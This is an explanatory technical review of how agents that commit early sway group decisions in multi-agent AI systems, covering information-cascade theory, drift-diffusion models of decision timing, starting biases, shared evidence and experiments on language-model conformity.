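# Influence of early-committing agents on collective decisions in multi-agent AI systems

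## What is early commitment, and how can it affect a group's decision?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI models, sometimes including people, that exchange messages while working on one task. The group often has to produce a single answer, such as a diagnosis, a verdict on a piece of code, or a choice between two bids. Its members rarely decide at the same time. Early commitment occurs when one or a few members settle on an answer, visibly to the others, before most of the group has decided. The others may then follow that answer, argue against it, or ignore it.

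Developers build groups of AI agents hoping that the members will catch each other's mistakes, but the members don't always do so. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 discussions in which groups of language models (programs that read and answer in text) ended on a wrong answer with 500 that ended on a right one. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both sets. Premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and it became more common in the second round, when the models first read each other's answers. These figures describe whole groups, so they don't show that one early member brought about the agreement.

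### Where it happens

In a debate, several language models work on the same question and read each other's answers. For example, three models might get a multiple-choice chemistry question. One posts "C" with a paragraph of reasoning, and the other two write their own paragraphs below it.

Models in a pipeline don't discuss a decision, because each model's output is just the next one's input. A hospital might use one model to mark referral letters as urgent or routine, a second to draft the reply, and a third to check the draft against the mark. No model after the first looks at the letter again, so the first model's answer stands even if it is wrong.

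Early commitment can also come from an AI whose answer is shown to a human committee. Suppose five people on a grants panel open an application and find a model's recommendation, "reject", at the top of the page. The model has no vote, but it has answered before any of them. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) argues that in mixed groups of people and models, if nothing governs when the group may close the question, the first agent to reach a confident conclusion pulls the others towards it. This argument is not based on measurements, but it fits with *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), which treats it as established that people who speak early in a discussion have more influence on it.

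### The terms

An agent here is any decision-maker in the group, whether a running copy of a language model, a component model inside a larger system, or a person. An agent commits when it settles on an answer that others can see or that counts towards the result. An early-committing agent does this before most of the group, and may well change its answer later.

Some researchers use "commitment" to describe a process inside a single model. A language model that reasons in writing before it acts can settle on an answer long before it states one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) puts the median point of settling about halfway through the written reasoning. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" only when a lone agent settles on one reading of its task so early that it shuts out useful revision. This internal commitment may explain why an agent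 is early or wrong, but it can't influence other agents until the agent shares its answer.

An agent can draw on private information, which it knows or works out independently of the others' answers, and social information, which it infers from their answers, arguments or silence. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks* (Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two for agents that see each other's choices but never the evidence behind them, much as a trader sees a competitor buy a stock without learning why. Language models in a debate usually reveal more, since they post their reasoning along with their answers.

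Finally, an aggregation rule turns individual answers into a group decision. *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compares six such rules. An option needs more than half of all votes under majority voting, the most votes under plurality voting and every vote under unanimous voting. Under the other three rules, agents rate the options, rank them or spread points across them. The rule affects whether agents that commit early can decide the outcome. In a group of three, two early agents can carry a majority vote by themselves, but the third can block them under unanimous voting.

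In some systems, agents don't vote but talk until enough of them agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *Voting or Consensus?* that groups working this way finished after 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for groups that voted. Part of that gap exists because the voting groups had to talk for three turns before they could vote. Still, a group that stops as soon as enough members agree has less time to challenge an early answer.

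### Who sees what, and when

In a simultaneous debate, all agents first answer independently, then read the others' answers and revise. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced debate between language models in this form. In a sequential debate, the agents speak in turn, and each one sees everything said before. In *When Order Matters* (2026), Xu, Hooi and Qiao use a sequential protocol that they credit to *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their last-round answers determines the group's decision.

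When three agents debate simultaneously, the group starts with three independent answers. In the sequential version, only the first of the twelve messages is independent, because every later one comes from an agent that has already read earlier messages. Some designs combine the two approaches. Kaesberg and colleagues had their agents respond in turn by default, but also tried a variant in which every agent drafts a solution before any of them interact.

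### Belief as a number

Models of group decisions usually express an agent's belief as a log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the agent gives to answer A to the probability it gives to answer B. An agent that is 70% confident in A has a belief of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Equal confidence in both answers gives 0, 90% confidence in A gives about 2.2, and 70% confidence in B gives about −0.85.

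The logarithm lets us combine independent pieces of evidence by addition. Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and two separate clues each justify 70% confidence in A. Each clue adds about 0.85 to the log-odds, for a total of about 1.7, which converts back to roughly 84% confidence in A. If one clue favours A and the other favours B with equal strength, they cancel.

The sum is valid only if the clues are independent, and Karamched and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice. Independence is especially doubtful for language models. If two copies of one model make the same mistake for the same reason, they provide only one piece of evidence, and an agent that counts them as two will be overconfident.

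A decision threshold is the level of belief at which an agent stops collecting evidence and commits to an answer. An agent with a threshold of 0.85 (in log-odds) commits once it is 70% sure, and one with a threshold of 2.2 waits until it is 90% sure. A rational onlooker who knows the threshold, and knows that the agent decided on private evidence alone, adds about that amount to its own belief in the answer. An onlooker who doesn't know the threshold can give the answer too much weight. *Diversity Improves Speed and Accuracy in Social Networks* (Karamched, Stickler and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that assume everyone else has the same threshold as they do. When such an agent has a threshold of 2.2 and sees a neighbour with a threshold of 0.85 commit, it adds 2.2 to its own belief. If it was already leaning even slightly toward the same answer, it commits immediately.

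A single agent can also have different thresholds for the two answers. A fraud detector might flag a payment at 60% confidence but clear one only at 99%. Threshold asymmetry here means any difference in thresholds, whether within one agent or between agents. Because the detector needs less confidence to flag a payment than to clear it, if it has done neither for a while, the evidence it has gathered probably points towards a legitimate payment.

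### Three agents, one changed result

Three agents must choose between A and B. Privately, one favours A and two favour B, each with 70% confidence. If they vote independently, B wins two to one.

If the agents speak in turn and the one whose evidence favors A goes first, the second agent's own evidence (−0.85) and the answer it has just heard (+0.85) cancel out. It has no reason to prefer either option and defers to the earlier speaker. A now has two votes, and the third agent can no longer change the result. If the third agent counts both statements as separate evidence, it will say A as well.

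| Protocol | Private answers, in speaking order | Stated answers | Group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | A, B, B (no order) | A, B, B | B |
| In turn | A, B, B | A, A, A | A |
| In turn | B, A, B | B, B, B | B |
| In turn | B, B, A | B, B, B | B |

The rows differ only in who saw what, and when. The agents, their evidence, the question and the voting rule stay the same. With these habits of deference, the group always adopts the first speaker's private view, so if each agent is right 70% of the time, the group is too. Independent votes from the same three agents would be right about 78% of the time. When this pattern continues through a longer sequence, with each agent following its predecessors regardless of its own information, it is called an information cascade.

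Deferring to an early agent can also improve the group's decision. Suppose the agent with A in the example has much better evidence, enough for 90% confidence, while the others stay at 70%. The total is then 2.2 − 1.7, or about 0.5 in favour of A, so A is more likely to be right, at roughly 62%. An independent vote would still reject A, but the group would choose it if the others deferred to the early agent.

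### How an agent comes to be early

The simplest reason an agent commits first is that someone assigned it to speak first. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the same agent speaks first on every question, even those it knows nothing about, so its place in the speaking order is no evidence of whether its answer is right.

Other agents commit early because they need less evidence. Karamched and colleagues use the example of friends choosing between two new products. They all read reviews and watch what the others buy. Someone who is satisfied after a couple of reviews will buy before someone who wants to read twenty, but is also more likely to choose badly.

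An agent with a starting bias begins partway to its threshold, which has a similar effect. In *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 independent agents with identical thresholds, each with an even chance of starting neutral or halfway towards the wrong answer. In the run they show, the first agent to decide was biased and chose the wrong answer, in about a thousandth of the time the last agent took. A language model instructed to expect fraud would presumably have a starting bias of this kind.

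An agent may also finish sooner because it is a smaller model, writes out less reasoning or runs on a less busy server. None of these affects whether its answer is right. Finishing sooner matters only in systems that publish answers as they arrive, and it matters a good deal there if *Analytic Abduction* is correct that the fastest confident agent has in effect voted to close the question.

Some agents commit early because they have better evidence. In the model in *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2023), the best-informed agents tend to decide first because clear evidence moves their belief quickly towards the threshold for deciding. People seem to behave similarly. In the experiment in *Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups* (Kurvers, Wolf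 and colleagues, 2015), 219 students in 11 groups saw a picture of a school of fish for two seconds and were asked whether it held enough sharks to make them flee. They answered privately, then again with everyone's choices visible as they came in. Students who had been right in private tended to answer earlier in the public round.

All of these cases look the same to an observer, who sees only that one answer arrives before the rest. Treating speed as a sign of knowledge works well in the setting Reina and colleagues describe, where no agent starts with a bias, but badly in the one Linn and colleagues describe, where some do.

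### Early, unchanging, or in the majority

Being early is easy to confuse with two other sources of influence, one of which is never changing an answer. A committed agent, as the term is used here, keeps its answer regardless of when it gave it. In the mathematical models above, every decision is final, so agents that decide early are also committed, and the models can't separate the two effects. By contrast, a language model that opens a debate speaks again in every round and can drop its first answer.

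Early speakers can also prevail because they outnumber the others. In one of the set-ups that Xu and colleagues tested, two copies of a weaker model speak before a single stronger one. If the group ends on the weaker models' answer, that could be because they spoke first or because they hold two of the three votes. Testing only this order can't show which, so the experiment also has the stronger model speak first, while the weaker pair keeps its two votes. A difference between the results then comes from the speaking order, including its effects on the later conversation.

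Going first does not always help. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), language models with different tastes planned a group trip, and each meeting was run three times so that every participant took every place in the speaking order. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first, probably because the later speakers had learned what the others wanted. Most of the first speakers' successful proposals came after they had asked the others for input.

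## Why do agents copy earlier choices, and how often does copying lead to error?

In the three-agent example, the second agent deferred to the first because the evidence for each side was equal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists other reasons agents can have to copy: punishments for dissenters, benefits from choosing what everyone else chooses, and a liking for conformity. The paper's model excludes all of these. Its agents want only to be right and reason perfectly from what they see, but whole groups of them still settle on the wrong answer.

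Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached the same conclusion and illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people arrive one at a time. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels her own tip for B, leaving only the 51% chance that A is better, so she chooses A too. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

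The second person loses nothing by joining the first, but the people after her can't infer her own tip from her choice. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality. If she had followed her tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B.

### Why the third agent ignores its own signal

In the model of Bikhchandani et al., answers A and B each start with a 50% chance of being right, rather than one starting at 51%. Each agent gets a private signal, which is right with probability p, and sees the choices of all earlier agents but not their signals. An agent whose evidence is balanced flips a coin. Let p be 70%, so that one signal shifts the log-odds by 0.85, as before.

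The first agent has only its signal to go on. If it says A, everyone knows that its signal favoured A.

The second agent also says A if its signal agrees. If its signal favours B, the two signals cancel and it flips a coin.

Now suppose that the first two agents have both said A and the third agent's signal favours B. The first answer adds 0.85 to the log-odds of A. The second adds less, because the second agent may have tossed a coin. Once the first agent has said A, the second says A 85% of the time if A is right and 65% of the time if B is right, so its answer adds ln(0.85/0.65), or about 0.27. The two answers total about 1.12. The third agent subtracts 0.85 for its own signal, which leaves 0.27, or a 57% probability that A is right, so it says A.

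The third agent would say A whichever answer its own signal favoured, so its choice reveals nothing about that signal. The fourth agent therefore learns no more from earlier choices than the third did, and neither does the fifth. This pattern is called an information cascade, and in the basic model it continues indefinitely.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals must have differed. The third agent is then in the same position as the first, and the process starts again.

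### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose A is right. The first two agents both say A with probability p(1 + p)/2, which is 59.5% for p = 70%. They both say B with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the next pair starts afresh with the same odds. The long-run probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 19.5% divided by the 79% of cases in which a pair agrees. In general it is

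(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which for p = 70% is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%.

If eleven agents received the same signals as agents answering in turn but answered independently, their majority vote would be wrong about 8% of the time. Adding more agents would make the independent vote more accurate, but it would hardly affect the cascade, because only about one sequence in 2,400 gets past the tenth agent without a cascade starting. A thousand agents answering in turn would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

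Copying helps the agent that copies, since an agent is right 70% of the time alone and 75% of the time in a cascade. But eleven agents could have been right 92% of the time by pooling what they knew. Because of this loss, Banerjee finds, people who don't yet know their place in the line might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. If the first eleven agents answered without seeing each other's choices, everyone after them could be right about 92% of the time.

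The 25% figure assumes that indifferent agents flip a coin. In Banerjee's formal model, they follow their own signal instead, an assumption he chose because it minimizes herding. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) uses the same rule, under which every agent reveals its signal until one answer leads by two. The chance of a wrong cascade is then (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or about 16% for p = 70%. If indifferent agents defer to the one before them, as in the three-agent example, the group is wrong whenever the first agent is wrong.

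| How an agent with balanced evidence decides | Wrong if signals are right 55% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the previous agent | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Flips a coin | 43% | 25% | 6% |
| Follows its own signal | 40% | 16% | 1% |
| No copying: majority of eleven | 37% | 8% | 0.03% |

In their 2021 review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues treat ties as a teaching convenience, since slight changes to the set-up would remove them and leave similar results. Cascades do still form without ties, but the table shows that the error rate can double depending on the tie-breaking rule. Real agents will seldom be perfectly indifferent, and a small shared preference can break ties as the 51% does in the restaurant example. If several copies of one language model all slightly preferred the option listed first, they would decide every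 close call in the same direction.

### What the result depends on

The agents in the model can say only "A" or "B", which hides how sure they are. If the third agent had to report a probability instead, it would report 57% for A after a private signal for B, and 88% after a signal for A. The fourth agent could infer the signal from that report and combine it with its own, so no cascade would form. Banerjee gives a similar counterexample, in which each agent guesses an unknown average and can name any number. Every guess then reveals what the agent knew, and the guesses converge on the truth.

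A wider range of options doesn't help if agents have no reason to adjust their choice to their evidence. In Banerjee's main model, the options are all the points on a line, and exactly one is right. Only some agents get a tip. Two agents with independent tips would almost never pick the same wrong point, so if their tips agreed, the point would be right. But an agent without a tip copies another agent, and observers can't tell that copy from a choice based on a second tip. If 70% of agents have tips and 70% of tips are right, there is about an 11% chance that nobody ever finds the right point, however large the group.

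The reasoning that language models post in a debate should make cascades less likely than in the cascade model. If the third agent wrote that its own reading favoured B but that it was deferring to the first two, the fourth could use that reading. In the 2021 review, agents who can see all their predecessors' signals eventually choose correctly. The benefit depends on agents reporting what they had found before they read the other answers, because an agent that only argues for the popular answer reveals no more than its vote would.

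The model also fixes the order of speaking and gives every agent equally good signals. When Bikhchandani and colleagues relax the second assumption, a small drop in the first agent's accuracy can greatly reduce the group's errors. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and every other agent's is right 70% of the time. The second agent then does best to follow the first whatever its own signal, so every later agent does too, and the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent is instead right 69% of the time, the second agent trusts its own signal when they differ. Its answer then gives later agents new information, and a cascade among them is wrong only about 20% of the time.

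The most accurate agent therefore helps most by deciding late, when it can overturn a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and his co-authors suggest that decision-makers should ideally go from least to most accurate, but they doubt that this order would arise by itself, because the best-informed have the least to gain from waiting. If agents can choose when to decide, others can also learn from how long they wait, which the basic model leaves out.

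Finally, the model limits how strong a signal can be. *Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the exact condition under which an agent ignores its signal. Let b be the probability of A given all public information, and let q be the probability that the next agent's signal is right. While b is between 1 − q and q, the agent's choice reveals its signal. Outside that range, the agent makes the same choice whatever its signal, so public belief stops changing. If q is 70%, for example, a public belief of 75% is enough for this to happen.

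Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that wrong herds can arise only if there is a limit on the strength of agents' private signals. If signals are unbounded, meaning that an agent occasionally gets evidence of any strength, up to near-certainty, then eventually one agent will have enough to contradict a mistaken crowd. They also distinguish herds from cascades, which the simple model does not. A herd forms when everyone acts alike from some point on, whereas a cascade requires that no private signal could have changed the choice. With unbounded signals, agents still end up in a herd, but a strong enough signal could have led any of them to break it. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper, confirms that with two possible states of the world, learning requires unbounded signals.

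How strong a signal an AI agent can get depends on its task. An agent checking a proof may occasionally find a decisive error, which is close to an unbounded signal. An agent judging whether a letter sounds polite probably never gets evidence that strong. But the theorem concerns very long sequences, and a debate among three agents may well end before any decisive evidence turns up.

In the version of their paper published in 2000, Smith and Sørensen also let agents have different preferences and found another way learning can stop. Beliefs can settle at a point where each type of agent keeps splitting between the two options and no one can draw a clear lesson from past choices. A group can therefore keep disagreeing after it has stopped learning.

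### Why a long cascade is easy to break

In the model, the answers of a thousand agents who have all said A contain no more evidence than the first two did, so the total is still 1.12 in favour of A. Any public clue for B that is right more than 57% of the time brings this below 0.85, and the next agent goes back to using its own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that public evidence weaker than a single private signal can end a cascade of any length. The clue need not reverse the group's choice at once, because it makes the next choices informative again, and these can correct a mistake.

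Repeated releases of public information make a correct cascade much more likely. In their calculations for signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no public information ever arrives. An average of one release per thousand agents raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They offer as a possible real case a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. The share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

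Public information released after a cascade has begun can only help, because the agents' choices no longer provide new evidence. But a weak public clue released before the first agent decides can leave some agents worse off. Early agents then rely less on their own signals, so their choices reveal less about those signals, and later agents lose more information than the clue provides.

Fragility also distinguishes cascades from other kinds of copying. When agents conform because dissent is penalized, or because they like to agree, each new follower makes the pattern stronger. This model can't explain why a group would ignore good new evidence because many members have already agreed.

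### What people do

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with coloured balls. Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held one light and two dark. The experimenters chose an urn at random without showing which. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back, and announce to the others which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned money. A single draw points to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the early guesses made one possible.

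People do abandon their own evidence, though less readily than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type. A rational participant should go against her own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than two to one, and when following the others would have been the better choice, most choices still followed the participant's own signal. On this evidence, the third agent in the worked example would usually have stuck to B, because the odds against its own signal were only 57 to 43. That would have made its choice slightly less accurate but given the fourth agent new information.

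People may also benefit from copying in a way the model leaves out. In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants guessed whether an urn was mostly green or mostly red. They could all see every signal, so a perfect reasoner would have learned nothing more about the urn from other people's choices. Participants who saw those choices still did better than those who didn't, presumably because the choices helped them interpret the signals. The same could be true of AI agents that read the same documents but differ in how well they interpret them.

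### Do language models behave as the model assumes?

In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove that a sequence of language model agents ends in a cascade. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review, to a few features. A separate program then combines these features with the earlier agents' actions by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The cascade still forms if each agent also shares its private observations with a limited number of successors.

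The proof relies on the second part. An agent programmed to apply Bayes' rule will behave as the 1992 papers predict, whatever language model supplies the features. An ordinary language model reading a transcript of earlier answers may not weigh evidence the same way. Jain and Krishnamurthy have a test for off-the-shelf models, borrowed from economics, that checks whether any set of preferences, together with some cost of paying attention, would make a model's recorded actions optimal in the situations it faced. They conclude from results like these that language models act as Bayesian agents with limited rationality. But the test examines how a single model responds to texts, and a model could pass it while giving far too much or too little weight to what other agents say.

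*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measures those weights directly, using a version of the urn experiment in which nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, played a professional. In the medical version, the model had to choose between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis. It was given one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the diagnoses of one to three equally reliable colleagues. The signals were right 70% of the time in an investment version and 55% of the time in a legal version.

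The models treated their colleagues' answers as evidence. When the symptom and those answers together made one diagnosis 67% likely, the models chose it 94% of the time. They chose it 99% of the time when it was 80% likely, and always when it was 89% likely. Their stated confidence also rose as the diagnosis became more likely.

A perfect Bayesian would give every piece of evidence a weight of 1. In the medical and investment versions, the models gave all evidence, including their own signal, a weight below 1. In the legal version, they gave their own signal a weight of 0.81 and the others' answers more than 1.55, the reverse of what Weizsäcker found in people. Taken at face value, the legal version's weights mean that a single earlier answer outweighs the model's own evidence, so a cascade would start with the second agent instead of the third and the group would repeat the first agent's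 answer. The extra harm is small with signals this weak, since the error rate would be 45% instead of 43% (see the table above). The same weights would do more harm with better signals, but the models didn't show these weights in the versions that had better signals.

It is also hard to tell what caused the shift, because only the legal version had 55% signals, so the weakness of the evidence and the legal setting changed together. The colleagues' answers were also scripted, and each trial ended with one decision that no other model saw. The experiment therefore tests the step that could start a cascade, not whether one model's mistake reaches the next. As *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out, social influence need not produce a cascade unless choices feed back into what later agents see.

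A rational cascade also requires early choices that reflect what the agents making them know. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of people in an experiment by Kremer and Debo (2016), in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that comes with a wait. Some of them know whether the product is good, and the others have to infer it from the wait caused by earlier purchases. No language model reproduced all the human results. With some models, the informed consumers' purchases didn't reliably depend on whether the product was good, so later agents could not have learned much from them, however well they reasoned.

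## Which agents commit first, and are they more or less likely to be right?

The cascade model fixes the order of speaking in advance, so an agent's position doesn't depend on the agent. In many systems, though, each agent answers when it is ready, and how much the others should trust an early answer depends on why it is early. Researchers usually study this with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists have used for decades to explain how long people and animals take to decide and how often they are right.

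### Belief as a wandering path

Suppose an agent reads through server logs to find out whether software (A) or hardware (B) caused an outage. Each line shifts its log-odds a little, sometimes in the wrong direction. If there are many lines, each of them weak evidence and independent of the rest, the agent's belief X follows a jagged path:

dX = μ dt + √(2D) dW

The drift μ is the average speed at which the evidence moves the belief towards the right answer. The noise D sets how widely the belief swings around that average, and W is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of random movement. The belief starts at X(0), which is zero for an agent with no initial leaning. The agent commits to A when the belief reaches +θ and to B when it reaches −θ. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, use the same equation for agents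 that gather evidence side by side and each make one irreversible decision.

If X is a correct log-odds, D equals μ, because the same observations cause both the drift and the swings. Setting both to 1 fixes the unit of time. After a time t, the drift has moved the belief by t and the noise has typically moved it by √(2t). At t = 0.01, the drift contributes 0.01 and the noise about 0.14, so very early decisions depend much more on chance than on the drift, though this doesn't always make them less accurate.

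### Agents that need less evidence

An unbiased agent that stops at a log-odds of θ is right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), by the definition of log-odds. This is 62% for θ = 0.5 and 88% for θ = 2.

Karamched and colleagues (2020) show that the first of N such agents decides at a time of about θ²/(4 ln N). In a group of 1,000, the first decision comes at about 0.009 if everyone's threshold is 0.5 and at about 0.145, or 16 times later, if it is 2. The threshold is squared because a random path takes about four times as long to wander twice as far. Group size matters much less, since going from a thousand agents to a million only halves the time to the first decision.

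Within either group, the first agent to answer is exactly as likely to be right as the last, as long as the agents have equal thresholds, no starting bias and separate evidence. An agent with a threshold of 2 needs about 1.5 units of time on average, so one that finishes at 0.145 has had an unusual run of clues all favoring the same answer. But those clues still add up to 2, the same total that every other agent in its group has to reach.

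That changes when thresholds differ between agents. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents are hasty, with a threshold of 0.5, and the other 900 are cautious, with a threshold of 2. By the same formula, the first hasty agent decides at about 0.014 and the first cautious one would decide at about 0.147. The group's first answer will almost certainly come from a hasty agent and be right 62% of the time, although nine in ten members would be right 88% of the time. The effect also occurs in small groups. In a group with one hasty and two cautious agents, the hasty one takes 0.12 units of time on average to decide and each of the others takes 1.5.

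### Agents that start with a leaning

Linn and colleagues work out how starting biases affect the order of decisions among agents that can't see each other's choices. What matters most is L, the distance from an agent's starting point to its nearer threshold. With thresholds at ±1, an unbiased agent has L₁ = 1, and one that starts halfway towards the wrong answer has L₀ = 0.5. In a large group containing both kinds, the chance that an unbiased agent decides first is proportional to

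(ln N)^((β − 1)/2) × N^(1 − β), where β = (L₁/L₀)² = 4.

The chance therefore falls roughly as N^−3, slowed a little by the logarithm. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 cuts it several hundredfold. If half the group is biased, the constant multiplying N^−3 is in the thousands, but the chance in a group of 1,000 is still well below one in a thousand. The second and third decisions follow the same rule with a larger constant, so in a big enough group the first several answers all come from the most biased agents.

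The first agents to decide also choose the answer they are biased towards, and in a large group the strength of the evidence hardly affects this. This depends on group size as well as bias. An agent that starts halfway towards the wrong answer and works alone still chooses correctly about 46% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased agent with the same threshold. But if thousands start there, noise will push a few to the wrong threshold almost immediately, before they have gathered enough evidence to offset their bias, and the group's first answer will come from one of them.

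The harm from initial biases depends on where they come from. If as many agents start halfway towards the right answer as towards the wrong one, the formulas in Linn and colleagues' proofs imply that the first decision is right about 62% of the time, because the first agent has in effect used a threshold of 0.5. If each agent's bias instead comes from real, independent past experience, so that 62% of agents initially lean the right way, the first decision is right 73% of the time. This is the accuracy expected from the full threshold, so deciding early does not make the decision less accurate. The worst case is a bias that most of the group shares and that is unrelated to the truth.

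Having different thresholds for the two answers works like a starting bias. A fraud detector that flags a payment at 60% confidence and clears one at 99% needs log-odds of 0.4 to flag and 4.6 to clear. It behaves like an agent with thresholds of 2.5 on both sides that starts 2.1 towards flagging. The first answer from a large group of such detectors would nearly always be a flag, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

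Agents that decide late are less affected by where they started. One that started close to a threshold and still hasn't decided must have been pushed away from it at some point, and after enough wandering its position no longer depends on its starting point. Linn and colleagues prove that the last agent to decide in a large group is right with the same probability as a lone agent with no bias, which is 73% in this example. In their simulations, this begins to show with around ten agents. They suggest that a large group could make better decisions by weighting its members' choices by the order in which they arrived.

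Two conditions matter here. First, the agents must ignore each other's choices. Bate and colleagues found that when agents can see these choices, those still undecided after the first burst of decisions decide less accurately. Second, the thresholds must stay fixed, because agents that lower their thresholds as a deadline approaches will make late decisions on less evidence.

Group size also affects whether the most biased agents decide first. They do so most of the time in groups of ten or more, and nearly always in groups of about a hundred, provided that the agents' starting points are far apart and the evidence isn't too strong. Debates between language models often have only three members. An agent that starts halfway to the wrong answer takes 0.41 units of time to decide on average, compared with 0.46 for an unbiased one, so bias gives a much weaker speed advantage in a group of three.

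Noise can make an agent decide early in the same way. An agent's typical speed depends on L²/(4D), so quadrupling D speeds it up as much as halving the distance to the threshold. With a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1, an unbiased agent is right 73% of the time when D is 1, but only 56% of the time when D is 4. The noisier agent overreacts to each clue, and its belief is no longer a correct log-odds.

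### Agents with better evidence

Reina and colleagues describe a case where agents that commit early are more likely to be right, whereas in the cases so far being early was either harmless or a bad sign. Their agents have the same thresholds and noise and no starting bias, but some have a higher drift because they get clearer evidence. Each agent knows how evidence quality varies across the group but not how good its own evidence is, so none of them adjusts for its own quality. With a threshold of 2 and a D of 1, an agent with a drift of 0.5 takes 1.85 units of time on average and is right 73% of the time, while an agent with a drift of 2 takes 0.96 units and is right 98% of the time.

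If agents know how good their evidence is and weigh it correctly, the gain in accuracy disappears. Evidence that is four times as strong then raises both μ and D to 4. The agent reaches a threshold of 2 in a quarter of the time, but its accuracy is still 88% because it stops as soon as it is 88% sure. It would be more accurate only if it used the time saved to gather more evidence.

Clear evidence also has less effect than bias on which agent decides first. In a large group where half the agents are well informed (a drift of 2) and half are less so (a drift of 0.5), the mathematics that Linn and colleagues use implies that a well-informed agent decides first about three-quarters of the time, and that this share levels off as the group grows. The first decision is right about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a randomly chosen agent. By contrast, the chance that a biased agent decides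 first keeps rising towards certainty as the group grows. In a large group with some well-informed members and some strongly biased ones, the biased members will therefore tend to decide first.

Animals sometimes show the pattern that Reina and colleagues predict. They cite experiments in which the first fish to choose was generally no less accurate than later ones. In ant colonies moving home, workers that already know one of the candidate nests well commit to it earlier than other workers, according to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*. Their familiarity is good evidence as long as the nest is still a good one, but it biases them if the nest has, for example, flooded since their last visit.

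### Agents that share some of their evidence

All the results above assume that each agent has its own evidence. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers*. At each step in their model, all agents receive the same observation with probability c and separate observations otherwise. The agents have equal thresholds and no bias, they can't see each other's decisions, and they don't know which observations are shared.

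The first agent to decide is right less often than the others when agents share some but not all of their observations, and its disadvantage is greatest when they share about half. If they share none or all, it is right as often as any other agent. Accuracy rises almost steadily with the order of decision, and early agents can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones. The first agent also becomes less accurate as the group grows.

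The smallest version of the model has two agents. Each observation is worth exactly 1 unit of log-odds and points the right way 73% of the time. An agent commits once it is two observations ahead on either side. Alone, it would be right 88% of the time. If half the observations are shared, Stickler and colleagues' formula gives 86% for the agent that decides first, and the other agent must then be right 90% of the time to keep the average at 88%. (If both decide on the same step, chance determines which of them counts as first.)

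An agent is more likely to decide alone when the shared evidence is wrong. Suppose two agents each receive one shared and one private observation, and agent 1 commits because both of its observations favor the same answer. If that answer is wrong, agent 2's private observation is probably correct and cancels the shared one, leaving agent 2 undecided. If the answer is right, agent 2's private observation probably agrees with the shared one, and the two agents commit together.

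None of this shows in the agents' confidence, because they all stop at the same log-odds. Only someone who sees the order of the answers has a reason to trust the early ones less. A majority vote among the first fifth of agents to decide helps only slightly, because those agents were mostly misled by shared observations. The vote can still be less accurate than one agent picked at random.

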